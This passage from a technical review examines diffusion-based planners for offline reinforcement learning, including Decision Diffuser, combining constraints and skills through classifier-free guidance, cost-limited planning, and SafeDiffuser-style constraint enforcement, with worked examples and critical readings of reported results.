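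With the slot machine, their method came close to the best possible reward at every setting they tried, while conditioning on the return left the agent with no preference between the arms. They also tested FrozenLake, a game in which the agent often slips sideways. Decision Transformer did about as well as their method when the recorded behaviour was fairly good. When it was poor, their method still found reasonable policies, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than imitation.

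The results of the robot tests are less clear. Yang and colleagues added noise to the actions in Hopper, HalfCheetah and other tasks during both data collection and testing. Their method generally outperformed Decision Transformer, but so did a method that used a learned code without the constraint. Removing luck from the code therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

Ajay and colleagues propose making Decision Diffuser more robust by conditioning it on information about future states instead of returns. That wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because the information would also have to exclude the results of chance events. A label for "reaches the winning state" leads to the gamble just as surely as a label of 10.

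Both remedies also require learning an average of returns, which return conditioning was supposed to avoid. This estimate is simpler than a Q-function because it is an ordinary regression on recorded returns, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching.

Villaflor and colleagues (2022) addressed the same over-optimism by learning a set of possible futures, so that a planner can prepare for the bad ones. In the gamble example, the gamble's worst outcome is 0 and the safe action's is 5, so a planner that maximises the worst case chooses the safe action. This is the right choice here, but the rule ignores how likely the worst case is. The table adds a version in which the gamble wins 90 per cent of the time and is worth 9 on average.

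| What the planner maximises | Expected return if the gamble wins 10% of the time | Expected return if it wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Return shown in the plan | 1 | 9 |
| Average return | 5 | 9 |
| Worst-case return | 5 | 5 |

Planning for the worst makes most sense where failure is unacceptable, as in driving. It requires the planner to separate the effects of its own choices from those of chance. Yang and colleagues argue that the futures learned by Villaflor and colleagues' model still mix the two.

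### Using average labels in a diffusion planner

Decision Diffuser could use ESPER's labels without changing its noise model or sampler, by replacing each run's return with the average return of its cluster. This is enough in the two-action example because each outcome can result from only one action.

The new labels may not be enough in the three-action example if the safe action and the winning gamble lead to the same state. With these labels, a request for 1 selects only the safe runs, and the noise model correctly plans that state. But the inverse dynamics model, which doesn't receive the label, learned from all the recordings, in which a third of the transitions to that state came from the gamble. If it chooses actions in those proportions, the agent again earns −0.17 on average. The inverse dynamics model would also need the label to choose only among actions from the safe runs.

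## Can constraints learned separately be satisfied together?

A label can also name a constraint, such as "block A must end up above block B". Each recording in Ajay and colleagues' experiments has one such label, but a user may want a plan that satisfies two constraints, and no recording is labeled with both. Decision Diffuser adds together the guidance for each constraint. This worked well in two small tests, but the sum is only an approximation and doesn't guarantee that the plan satisfies either constraint. Later planners handle numerical limits on cost, or check a formula for the constraint while they generate the plan.

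### Adding up the guidance

Let $x$ be a trajectory and $y^1,\dots,y^n$ the labels of the constraints. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x\mid y^1,\dots,y^n)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y^1,\dots,y^n\mid x)$$

Now assume that the labels are independent once the trajectory is known. The last factor then splits into a product of terms $p(y^i\mid x)$, and a second use of Bayes' rule turns each term into $p(x\mid y^i)/p(x)$, up to a constant:

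$$p(x\mid y^1,\dots,y^n)\;\propto\;p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x\mid y^i)}{p(x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability, the same sum holds for the noise predictions. With a guidance weight $\omega$, the estimate that Ajay and colleagues use is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)+\omega\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y^i,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big]$$

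With one label, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. Each further label adds one pass through the network per denoising step, so generating a plan in 100 steps takes 300 passes with two constraints, compared with 200 with one.

For example, suppose a robot can end its run inside a small circle, outside a larger circle with the same centre, or in the ring between them. Half the recordings are labelled "inside the large circle" and the other half "outside the small circle". No recording has both labels, but both halves include runs that end in the ring.

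| Final position | All recordings | "Inside the large circle" | "Outside the small circle" | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner region | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | (1/2 × 0) ÷ 1/4 = 0 |
| Ring | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Outer region | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | (0 × 1/2) ÷ 1/4 = 0 |

Once the last column is rescaled to add up to 1, every plan ends in the ring, the only place that satisfies both constraints. Any positive guidance weight gives the same result, because zero raised to a positive power is zero.

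A trained network won't learn the zeros exactly, so even if its plans rarely violate a single constraint, they can violate a pair noticeably more often. Suppose the network gives the forbidden region a probability of 2 per cent under each label and 49 per cent to each of the other two regions. Plans for a single constraint then succeed 98 per cent of the time, but the product rule puts only 86 per cent of combined plans in the ring. The rate is lower because a combined plan can fail in two ways, and because dividing by the overall probability roughly doubles the weight of the inner and outer regions relative to the ring. Raising the guidance weight to 1.5 increases the success rates to 99.5 per cent for single constraints and 94 per cent for the pair.

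### Why the sum is only approximate

The independence assumption holds when the clean trajectory determines whether each constraint is satisfied. Once the final position is known, both labels are known, so neither adds information about the other. Ajay and colleagues state the assumption for the clean trajectory in their main text, but for the noisy one in their derivation. The denoising network works on noisy trajectories, for which the assumption can fail. At the start of denoising, the trajectory is pure noise and carries no information about where the robot will end. In the example, the chance that the robot ends outside the small circle is then 3/4, as in the recordings as a whole, but learning that it ends inside the large circle lowers this to 2/3.

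Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, analyse the error for a product of two models, $q^1$ and $q^2$. To sample from the product by denoising, the gradient at noise level $k$ should be

$$\nabla\log\int q^1(x_0)\,q^2(x_0)\,q(x_k\mid x_0)\,dx_0$$

Adding the two models' gradients gives instead

$$\nabla\log\int q^1(x_0)\,q(x_k\mid x_0)\,dx_0+\nabla\log\int q^2(x_0)\,q(x_k\mid x_0)\,dx_0$$

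The first expression multiplies the models and then adds noise, while the second adds noise to each model and then multiplies the results. The two are equal only when no noise remains.

The earlier Gaussian example shows the size of the error. Plan quality $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and a measured return is $x$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Suppose the user requests 2 on each of two such measurements. The labels are identical, so their guidance differences are too, and adding them is the same as doubling the guidance weight. At $\omega=1$, the earlier formula for guided denoising therefore gives an average quality of $2(1-2^{-2})=1.5$.

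| The two labels | Correct average | Product rule without noise | Guided denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent measurements | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| The same measurement twice | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

In the first row, the error comes only from noise. In the second row, the labels aren't independent, so the rule counts the same evidence twice and would be wrong even without noise. Constraints that largely overlap would have a similar effect, and the planner would follow them more strongly than the user intended.

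Du and colleagues correct the first error by pausing at each noise level. The summed gradient $g$ is the exact gradient of some density at every level, just not of the density that ordinary denoising needs. They therefore repeat small random steps,

$$x\leftarrow x+\frac{\eta}{2}\,g(x)+\sqrt{\eta}\,z$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $z$ fresh standard normal noise, until the sample has settled into that density, and only then move to the next level. At the last level the density is the right one. In the Gaussian example, enough of these steps would bring the average from 1.50 down to 1.33.

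The second change is to have the network output a single number, an estimate of the log-probability up to a constant, and compute the noise prediction from its gradient. The sampler can then compare the probabilities before and after a step and reject some bad steps. The change doubles the memory and computation per prediction, and the better samplers can take five times as long as ordinary denoising, which would raise Decision Diffuser's time per action from 1.26 seconds to about six.

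Both changes were tested on images of coloured shapes. The network learned from labels that give the position of one object per image, and the test combined up to five positions. Scores are the percentage of images with every object in the right place.

| Network and sampler | One position | Five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, ordinary denoising | 70.8 | 57.4 |
| Standard network, repeated steps | 79.1 | 62.3 |
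| Log-probability network, ordinary denoising | 71.0 | 51.0 |
| Log-probability network, repeated steps with rejection | 91.6 | 72.7 |

The corrections help about as much with one position as with five. With one position there is no sum to correct, so much of the gain must come from repairing ordinary sampling errors. Accuracy also falls with every sampler as the number of positions rises. A separate test on two-dimensional distributions is better evidence that the sum itself causes problems. In that test, ordinary denoising did much worse than the repeated steps even when Du and colleagues gave it the same amount of computation.

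Decision Diffuser uses no such correction, and it isn't clear how much one would help a planner. In An and Zhou's AntMaze tests, a similar correction helped at only one setting.

### NOT and OR

To exclude a constraint, Ajay and colleagues subtract its guidance difference instead of adding it. For a plan that satisfies $y^1$ but not $y^2$, the estimate is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)+\omega\Big(\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y^1,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big]-\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y^2,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big]\Big)$$

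This corresponds to dividing by $p(y^2\mid x)$, whereas logical negation would multiply by $1-p(y^2\mid x)$. The negation factor can't exceed 1, but $1/p(y^2\mid x)$ grows without limit as the unwanted label becomes less likely, so division gives more and more weight to such trajectories. In the circle example, plans for "inside the large circle and not outside the small one" should end in the inner region, and 93 per cent of them do with the imperfect network above. Du and colleagues soften the effect of division by using only the square root of the unwanted model's density.

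Ajay and colleagues demonstrate NOT with the request "block $i$ above block $j$, and not block $j$ above block $i$". Any arrangement that satisfies the first half also satisfies the second. They show the result in videos and give no success rate, so it is hard to tell whether the subtraction had any effect.

OR is harder because it requires a sum of probabilities. The gradient for an even mixture of two conditions is

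$$\nabla\log\Big(\tfrac12 p_1+\tfrac12 p_2\Big)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}\,\nabla\log p_1+\frac{p_2}{p_1+p_2}\,\nabla\log p_2$$

where $p_i$ is short for $p(x\mid y^i)$. The network supplies the two gradients but not the probabilities that weight them. Ajay and colleagues therefore list OR as unsupported. The log-probability network of Du and colleagues comes close, but it leaves an unknown constant in each probability, and they simply assume that the constants are equal.

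The missing OR may matter little in practice, because a planner can choose one of the two constraints with equal probability at the start of an episode and condition on that one alone. This samples exactly from the even mixture, but the planner may choose a constraint that is impossible in the current situation when the other would have been easy.

### Circles and blocks

Ajay and colleagues tested the combination rule on a version of the circle example in which a simulated robot moves in a plane. Each of the 1,000 expert runs lasts up to 50 steps and ends either within 1 unit of the centre or at least 0.7 units from it. Decision Diffuser satisfied each constraint alone in 100 per cent of attempts and both together in 91.3 ± 2.6 per cent.

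The paper gives no baseline for the combination. The ring makes up 51 per cent of the large circle's area, so if the recorded end points were spread evenly over the circle, a planner that ignored the second label would satisfy both constraints about half the time. The result is far above that. The fall from 100 to 91.3 per cent also resembles the example with an imperfect network, where the success rate was near-perfect for each constraint alone and 94 per cent for the pair.

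The larger test uses a simulated Kuka robot arm with seven joints and four blocks. Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on 10,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled "block $i$ above block $j$" for the relevant pair of blocks. The arm has to build a tower of four in the stacking test, and put some blocks above others in the rearrangement test, which may require two towers. To test several constraints at once, they requested both "block $i$ above block $j$" and "block $j$ above block $k$". The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

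| Test | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint, stacking | 45.6 ± 3.1 | 58.0 ± 3.1 |
| One constraint, rearrangement | 58.9 ± 3.4 | 62.7 ± 3.1 |
| Several constraints, stacking | – | 60.3 ± 3.1 |
| Several constraints, rearrangement | – | 67.2 ± 3.1 |

With one constraint, Decision Diffuser outperforms Diffuser in stacking by 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, but its lead in rearrangement is smaller than one standard error. Two value-based methods, including CQL, never succeeded. The comparison has no Diffuser result for several constraints, although guiding Diffuser with the summed gradients of several predictors would have been a natural baseline.

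Surprisingly, satisfying several constraints was no harder than satisfying one, even though a plan that meets them all must also meet each one. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Most failures may also have little to do with the constraints. If the arm usually fails by dropping a block or following a faulty plan, an extra constraint would barely lower the success rate. Feng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because voting out faulty plans raised Decision Diffuser's success rate in block stacking.

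The combinations are also less new to the planner than they sound. Ajay and colleagues write that they provided no demonstrations for the combined constraints, but their appendix says the demonstrations build towers of four blocks. Any such tower settles the order of all six pairs of blocks. The planner was therefore trained on recordings that each satisfy several chains of three blocks, even though each label mentions only one pair.

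As a rough baseline, if all 24 orders were equally common, a tower in random order would satisfy a requested pair half the time and a requested chain of three a sixth of the time. The 60.3 per cent success rate for chains is good evidence that the summed guidance influences the order, but the 58.0 per cent for single pairs is much weaker evidence that the label influences it. Rearrangement is a better test of new behaviour because the demonstrations don't include two towers. Decision Diffuser did at least as well on that task.

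The Kuka experiments used a conventional controller in place of the inverse dynamics model, so they do not test that model, which is most likely to fail when constraints are combined. Ajay and colleagues also note that the demonstrations need to show many ways of satisfying each constraint, because otherwise the plans for two constraints may have nothing in common.

Decision Diffuser produces incoherent behaviour when no trajectory can satisfy all the constraints, such as when block A must be above block B and B above A. The product of the probabilities is then zero everywhere, so there is no distribution to sample from. But the planner can still add the noise estimates at every step, so denoising always ends with a plan, without any warning that the request was impossible.

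### Limits on cost

Many constraints come as a number, such as a maximum total time spent too close to an obstacle. The usual description adds a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ to each step and requires the total cost $C(\tau)$ to stay within a limit $l$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a planner for limits that the user can change after training. They want to sample from

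$$p^*(\tau\mid l)\;\propto\;p_\beta(\tau)\;\mathbb I\big[C(\tau)\le l\big]\;\exp\big(\lambda R(\tau)\big)$$

Here $p_\beta$ is the distribution of recorded trajectories, $\mathbb I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner favours a high return $R$. This is again a product. The return factor changes smoothly and has a useful gradient, but the cost factor jumps from 1 to 0 at the limit and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient can't guide the planner towards trajectories within the limit.

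Their method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, therefore steers by the two quantities in different ways. The cost limit is a label, which the planner strengthens with classifier-free guidance. The return enters through the gradient of a separate predictor, as in Diffuser. In terms of the gradient of the log-probability, which Chen and colleagues write as $s_\theta$, each denoising step follows

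$$(1+w)\,s_\theta(\tau_k,l)-w\,s_\theta(\tau_k,\varnothing)+\lambda\nabla R_\phi(\tau_k)$$

where $w$ is one less than the guidance weight $\omega$. The label differs from a requested return because it sets an upper bound. A recorded trajectory with a cost of 4 is an example of how to stay within a limit of 4, but also within a limit of 10 or 30. They chose a label for the cost partly because predictors of cost worked badly on noisy trajectories, where the correlation between predicted and true cost was low and unstable.

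**Relabelled rewards.** In many datasets the runs with the highest returns also have high costs, for instance because a fast car takes more risks. A gradient towards higher return can then push a plan over its cost limit. Chen and colleagues train the return predictor on altered returns to prevent this:

$$\hat R(\tau)=R(\tau)+r_{\text{us}}\,h_f(\tau),\qquad r_{\text{us}}<0$$

The indicator $h_f$ is 1 if the trajectory has any cost in its first $f$ steps, which the agent will carry out before it plans again. Later costs incur no penalty, since the agent may still avoid them when it replans. The penalty is large enough that any trajectory with an early cost ranks below every trajectory without one, whatever their returns. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and plans of three steps, the penalty would have to exceed 2.71.

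The relabelling provably lowers cost compared with using the original returns, if moving away from early costs also reduces total cost along the denoising path and this effect is larger than the approximation error. The proof doesn't show that the plan stays within the cost limit. The relabelling also doesn't depend on the limit, so the return gradient discourages every early cost, even when the user has set a high limit.

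DSRL is a collection of 38 offline tasks with costs, in which simulated robots and cars must run, navigate or drive. Chen and colleagues set a cost limit of 10 on every task and averaged results over 20 episodes and three trained planners. Their method stayed within the limit on 36 tasks, compared with 27 for the next best of seven other methods. On 21 tasks, it had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. On the two tasks where it exceeded the limit, its average cost was 4.56 times the limit (DroneCircle) and 2.74 times the limit (PointCircle1).

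Staying within the limit here means keeping the *average* cost within it. On seven of the 36 tasks the average was at least 90 per cent of the limit, so single episodes must often have exceeded it unless their costs hardly varied. Using the average matches the formal goal, which concerns expected cost, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who needs every episode to be safe. The method can also stay within the limit but perform poorly. On the Walker2d task it scored a return of 0.09 with a cost just below the limit, while a method that switches between several policies scored 0.80 with almost no cost.

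The ablations support using a label for cost and a gradient for return. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two, average cost was 1.11 to 9.38 times the limit across the five tasks they tried. With the original arrangement, it was between 3 and 63 per cent of the limit on the same tasks. Removing the cost label led to violations, and removing the return gradient lowered the return. Without relabelling, stronger return guidance pushed the cost over the limit.

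How closely the planner keeps to the limit also depends on the balance between the two kinds of guidance. The next table shows results on the driving tasks as return guidance is made up to eight times stronger. A cost of 1 equals the limit.

| Cost guidance $w$ | Cost, weak return guidance | Cost, strong return guidance | Return, strong return guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
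| 2 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Most settings are safe, so the method doesn't need careful tuning here. But with strong return guidance, the average cost can be anywhere from 2 to 18 under the same limit of 10.

Chen and colleagues also varied the limit without retraining. At limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks, the cost stayed below the limit, and the return improved as the limit rose. They then changed the limit from 1 to 3 to 10 within one episode, and the agent adjusted each time. Staying below a limit is a less demanding test than tracking a requested return, because an agent that stays far below the limit still passes. The results do show that the label changes behaviour, whereas there is little published evidence that Decision Diffuser's return label does.

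### Enforcing a constraint during generation

Labels and gradients make violations rarer, but any plan could still break the constraint. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead changes each denoising step so that the finished plan must comply. The user writes the constraint as a function $b(x)$ that is zero or more when the planned state $x$ is allowed. For a robot under a ceiling 1.5 metres high, $b$ could be 1.5 minus the height of its head in metres.

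At each denoising step the diffusion model proposes a change $\hat u$ to every planned state. SafeDiffuser replaces it with the closest change $u$ that satisfies

$$\frac{db}{dx}\,u+\alpha\big(b(x)\big)\ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Finding $u$ is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers.

Suppose $\alpha(b)=0.5\,b$ and a noisy plan has the robot's head at 1.7 metres, so $b=-0.2$. The condition requires the height to fall by at least 0.1 in this step. If the model's output lowers the head by only 0.02, SafeDiffuser increases the fall to 0.1, but it leaves a fall of 0.15 unchanged. A head at 1.3 metres may rise by at most 0.1, which is half the distance to the ceiling, so it can't cross the ceiling.

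A second constraint adds a second condition to the same program. Combining constraints this way requires neither an assumption of independence nor division by overall probabilities. If the conditions contradict each other, the solver finds no solution, so the user learns that the request was impossible.

In a Walker2d task with a roof, the worst margin was −9.4 for Diffuser, −0.6 with classifier guidance and 0.0 for SafeDiffuser. A negative margin means a violation. SafeDiffuser scored 0.31, close to Diffuser's 0.35, while classifier guidance lowered the score to 0.21. In a maze, SafeDiffuser took about 0.11 seconds per denoising step, compared with 0.007 for Diffuser.

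Some of SafeDiffuser's margins were negative, by less than a millionth. Xiao and colleagues suggest rounding errors or the gaps between denoising steps as the cause. The proof also allows tiny violations, because it shows only that a violation shrinks exponentially. In the ceiling example, the violation would halve at each step, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05, and would be about 0.0002 after ten steps, but it would never reach zero.

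Enforcing the constraint early in denoising can also leave a jump in the planned path. Once a state is on one side of an obstacle, it can't pass through to the other side, even if the rest of the path ends up there. Xiao and colleagues offer two variants that start with a loose constraint and tighten it as the noise disappears. *DiRecT* (2026) goes further and steers towards a final trajectory that satisfies the constraint, without restricting the noisy intermediate trajectories, which the robot will never carry out.

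### From a safe plan to a safe robot

SafeDiffuser's guarantee covers the states in the plan, which the robot may not reach. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between planning and control. Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, measured the gap's effect on Hopper with a limit on torso height. They compared SafeDiffuser, their own method SafeStreamingFlow, and SafeFlowMatcher, which applies similar conditions to flow matching, a relative of diffusion. All the plans satisfied the constraint.

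| Method | Score | Violation rate in execution | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 16.6 ± 13.7 | 85% | 1,012 ms |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 13.5 ± 5.0 | 99% | 830 ms |
| SafeStreamingFlow | 51.4 ± 3.4 | 0% | 7 ms |

The paper's text gives violation rates of 46 to 85 per cent for the earlier methods, which doesn't match its results table. Diffuser scored 71.2 without the limit enforced, so enforcing the constraint on the plan removed most of the performance and still didn't keep the robot safe. Xiao and colleagues had found almost no loss of score for SafeDiffuser on Hopper, at 0.43 compared with 0.46. The two papers define the height constraint differently, and the later figures come from a run of the method by researchers proposing a competing one.

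Jang and colleagues argue that repeated corrections to the noisy states also make a plan physically inconsistent, so the robot can't follow it. SafeStreamingFlow avoids this by generating one state at a time as the robot moves. A network predicts the next position and velocity, a simple feedback controller computes the action that would lead there, and a filter changes that action as little as possible to satisfy the constraint before the robot executes it. The filter solves one small optimization problem per time step, instead of one for every planned state at every denoising step.

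The stronger guarantee needs stronger assumptions. SafeDiffuser requires a known, differentiable formula for the constraint, enough denoising steps, and a quadratic program that has a solution at each step. SafeStreamingFlow also needs a model of how actions change the state, a safe starting point, and a safe action at every later step. Jang and colleagues don't prove that such an action will always exist. In the largest maze, the filter sometimes found no safe action, and a few runs violated the constraint. On one of two simulated racing tracks, the filter reduced the violation rate from 97 to 20 per cent.

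Other recent methods have similar requirements. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) moves trajectories back into the permitted region during denoising, and assumes known dynamics and convex obstacles. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm in a mapped workspace, but Decision Diffuser was attractive because it could learn from recordings alone. Labels can also represent a constraint that is hard to write as a formula, as long as someone can identify which recordings satisfy it.

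This kind of guarantee also depends on how accurate the dynamics model is. SafeStreamingFlow's proof assumes that each action has exactly the effect the model predicts. If a robot's foot slips, the next state may already be outside the permitted region, and the filter can't act until the step after that.

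## Can skills learned separately be combined?

A skill label specifies the kind of behaviour Decision Diffuser should generate, such as a particular running gait. Ajay and colleagues request two skills by adding up their guidance, using the same rule that combines constraints. But a robot can't use two gaits at once the way it can satisfy two constraints. In their experiment, a four-legged robot switched between two gaits although no demonstration contained a switch. The user couldn't choose which gait came first or when the robot switched. Later planners add a separate level that selects one skill or subgoal at a time.

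### Three gaits and a classifier

The experiment uses a simulated Unitree quadruped that can bound, pace or trot. In a bound, the front legs move together and so do the hind legs. In a pace, legs on the same side move together, and in a trot, diagonally opposite legs do.

Ajay and colleagues collected 2,500 demonstrations of each gait and trained Decision Diffuser on them. Each demonstration is labeled with three numbers, a 1 for the gait shown and a 0 for each of the other two. The robot's state has 56 numbers and its action has 12. Each plan covers 56 time steps, and a run lasts up to 250 steps.

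Ajay and colleagues trained a classifier on the same demonstrations to identify the gait at each moment. It takes the joint states from 10 consecutive time steps and outputs a probability for each gait. The planner then controlled the robot for 1,000 runs per request, and they counted how often each gait was the most probable.

| Request | Trotting | Pacing | Bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.2% |
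| Pacing | 1.4% | 97.7% | 0.9% |
| Bounding and pacing | 1.4% | 38.5% | 60.1% |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text swaps the two figures in the last row, giving 38.5 per cent to bounding and 60.1 per cent to pacing. Both gaits clearly appear in either version, but which one dominates is uncertain. For the other two pairs of gaits, the requested gaits also had the two largest shares.

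The averages alone don't show that any single run contained both gaits. Based on the single-gait results, if the robot had bounded throughout 61 per cent of the runs and paced throughout the rest, the averages would have been 60.3 per cent bounding, 38.7 per cent pacing and 1.0 per cent trotting, almost exactly the figures in the last row of the table.

The evidence for switching comes from individual runs. Ajay and colleagues plot the classifier's output over one run with both labels, and the most probable gait changes several times. They also show a run that begins with bounding and ends with pacing. They don't report how many of the 1,000 runs contained a switch or how long the robot kept to one gait.

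Another limitation is that the classifier has to choose among three gaits, so it would label even a stumble or an awkward blend as one of them. The 98.6 per cent total for the two requested gaits therefore doesn't establish that the robot performed either of them well.

### Why adding the labels themselves failed

Ajay and colleagues tried a simpler way to request two gaits: adding their labels and giving the network the sum. If the three positions stand for trotting, pacing and bounding, the labels for pacing (0, 1, 0) and bounding (0, 0, 1) add up to (0, 1, 1). Given this sum, the robot produced no recognisable gait.

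The network was trained only on labels with a single 1, or on the blank value, so nothing in training taught it to treat two 1s as a request for both gaits. The rule for combining guidance avoids this problem by running the network separately with each familiar label and adding up the noise predictions.

The failure shows that adding predictions works better than adding labels, but adding labels is an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline would choose one gait at random about every 50 steps and condition on that gait alone. It would also produce a mixture of bounding and pacing, without any rule for combining labels.

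### What did the robot combine?

"Combining skills" can mean at least three things:

- **At once:** every moment shows both skills, as when a robot trots while keeping its body low.
- **In alternation:** the robot shows one skill and then another, but the user doesn't control the order or the timing.
- **In a chosen order:** the user, or a higher level of the planner, decides which skill comes first and when to change.

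The gait experiment shows alternation between bounding and pacing. The two gaits can't happen at once, because the front legs would have to move together and in opposition. This rule also can't specify which gait comes first, because the sum is the same whatever the order of the labels.

Strictly, the rule shouldn't even produce plans that alternate between bounding and pacing. It multiplies a plan's probabilities under the two labels, and no demonstration contains both gaits, so a perfect model would give a plan that switches gait zero probability under either label. It would also give a plan that only bounds zero probability under the pacing label, and a plan that only paces zero probability under the bounding label. The product is therefore zero for every plan, which leaves none to sample.

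Combining contradictory block orders has the same problem and produced incoherent behaviour. Combining two running gaits worked better, probably because a robot can alternate between them, while a finished tower has only one order.

With a real network, small errors determine the result. In an invented example, the network gives 97 per cent of the probability under each of the three labels to plans with the matching gait, 1 per cent to each of the other two gaits, and 1 per cent to plans that switch between bounding and pacing. If the three labels are equally common, the rule gives the following shares when the user requests bounding and pacing.

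| Kind of plan | Guidance weight 1 | Guidance weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding throughout | 42.5% | 31.8% |
| Pacing throughout | 42.5% | 31.8% |
| Trotting throughout | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Switching between bounding and pacing | 14.5% | 36.3% |

Trotting almost disappears because it fits neither label. A bounding plan is three times as likely under the bounding label as overall, but 33 times less likely under the pacing label. A switching plan is as likely under either label as overall, so stronger guidance favours it over the pure plans. At a weight of 1, however, the result is mostly one gait or the other, so the rule for AND behaves much like OR.

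The agent also makes a new plan after every action, so it could alternate between gaits either because a single plan contains a switch or because each plan keeps to one gait but successive plans differ. The planner holds the 20 most recent states fixed, which should usually make a new plan continue the current gait. Running the classifier on the plans as well as the executed motion would show where the switches arise.

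In both cases the planner has to generalise beyond its data. The noise model must follow a history of bounding with pacing states, and the inverse dynamics model must find actions for the steps in between, though neither network was trained on an example of such a change. The runs suggest that the networks can do this for these gaits, but they provide little evidence about skills that are harder to connect.

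Ajay and colleagues don't report whether the robot kept its speed or fell when it changed gait, though such things can be measured. In *Preference Aligned Diffusion Planner for Quadrupedal Locomotion Control*, Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024) evaluated stability and velocity tracking for the same three gaits at different speeds. They also transferred their planner to real Unitree Go1 robots.

### Changing the label during a run

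The simplest way to perform skills in a chosen order is to request one and later replace it with another. In *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models*, O'Mahoney, Mitchell and colleagues did this with walking and crawling on a real ANYmal robot. They recorded a million time steps of each skill from two separate policies, with no transitions between the skills.

The model is a transformer that generates future actions from a history of observations, so it doesn't plan states. The skill label is an ordinary input, and classifier-free guidance acts only on the return, which here measures how closely the robot keeps to a target velocity. Because the skill and the return are separate inputs, the user can change the skill without changing the request for a high return.

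The robot switched between walking and crawling, and a plot of one switch shows no disruption in velocity tracking. O'Mahoney and colleagues describe the transitions as stable over the full range of velocities in the data, but they give no success rate. This is still better evidence of useful skill switching than the gait experiment, because the user controls the timing and the plot shows that the robot kept doing its task.

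The method still needs someone to decide when to switch. A robot that has to open a drawer and then move a mug should ideally make that decision itself.

### Choosing skills from an instruction

Liang, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *SkillDiffuser*, leave the choice to a second network. They object that Decision Diffuser depends on a fixed list of skills that people have defined in advance. SkillDiffuser learns its own list from camera images and written instructions, and it works in four steps:

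1. A transformer takes the instruction and the images so far, and outputs a list of 16 numbers.
2. The program replaces this output with the nearest of 20 learned lists, each of which represents one skill.
3. A diffusion model generates future states for that skill, using classifier-free guidance with a weight of 1.2. Each state is a numerical summary of a camera image.
4. An inverse dynamics model supplies the actions for the next eight time steps, after which the transformer chooses again.

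The interval is fixed, but a long sub-task can use the same skill for several intervals in a row. The planner never adds together the guidance for two skills.

Liang and colleagues tested SkillDiffuser on a simulated robot arm with 12 new instructions, such as "open drawer and move black mug right". It succeeded in 25.2 ± 2.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.9 ± 0.6 per cent for LISA, an earlier method that also learns skills from language but has no diffusion model. A transformer without skills succeeded in 13.3 per cent. If the ± values are standard errors, the lead over LISA is about 1.6 times its standard error. Liang and colleagues report an improvement over LISA of about 25 per cent, but their figures give 21 per cent.

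Two of the 12 instructions listed in the supplement to *SkillDiffuser* require a single movement rather than a sequence. Each has a new pairing of object and direction, such as "move white mug right". Nine of the others require two movements and one requires three.

SkillDiffuser averaged 43 per cent on single tasks. If each movement succeeded independently 43 per cent of the time, the average over the 12 instructions would be about 22 per cent. The actual result is slightly higher, so putting movements in sequence seems to add few failures, and most failures probably come from the individual movements.

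A second experiment tested whether the separate skill level helps. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, SkillDiffuser succeeded in 23.3 per cent of attempts. A version of the diffusion planner that used the instruction without the learned list of skills succeeded in 16.7 per cent. The difference favours the skill level, but it comes from three runs, and Liang and colleagues give no error margins.

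People can also interpret some of the skills. The model used 11 of its 20 skills on the robot-arm data, and several of these match phrases such as "open a drawer". Other skills have no clear meaning, according to the supplement.

Guidance on the skill label helped only slightly. On familiar instructions, the success rate was 39.3 per cent with a weight of 1, 46.7 per cent with the default of 1.2, 38.9 per cent with 1.8 and 33.5 per cent with 5. In the main results, the same default setting gave 43.7 ± 4.7 per cent, so the peak may be partly luck. The decline at 5 is more likely to be real, since guidance towards high returns also distorts plans when it is very strong.

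### Planning subgoals or compressed segments

Other planners divide a long task into unnamed parts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Diffusion for Offline Decision Making*, use subgoals, which are states that the agent should pass through. Their planner, HDMI, first looks for good subgoals in the recordings. It learns a value function that estimates how many steps separate two states, connects nearby states in a graph, and searches for the shortest path from start to finish. Recordings with similar starts and finishes share one set of subgoals, so a slow, winding run doesn't add poor ones.

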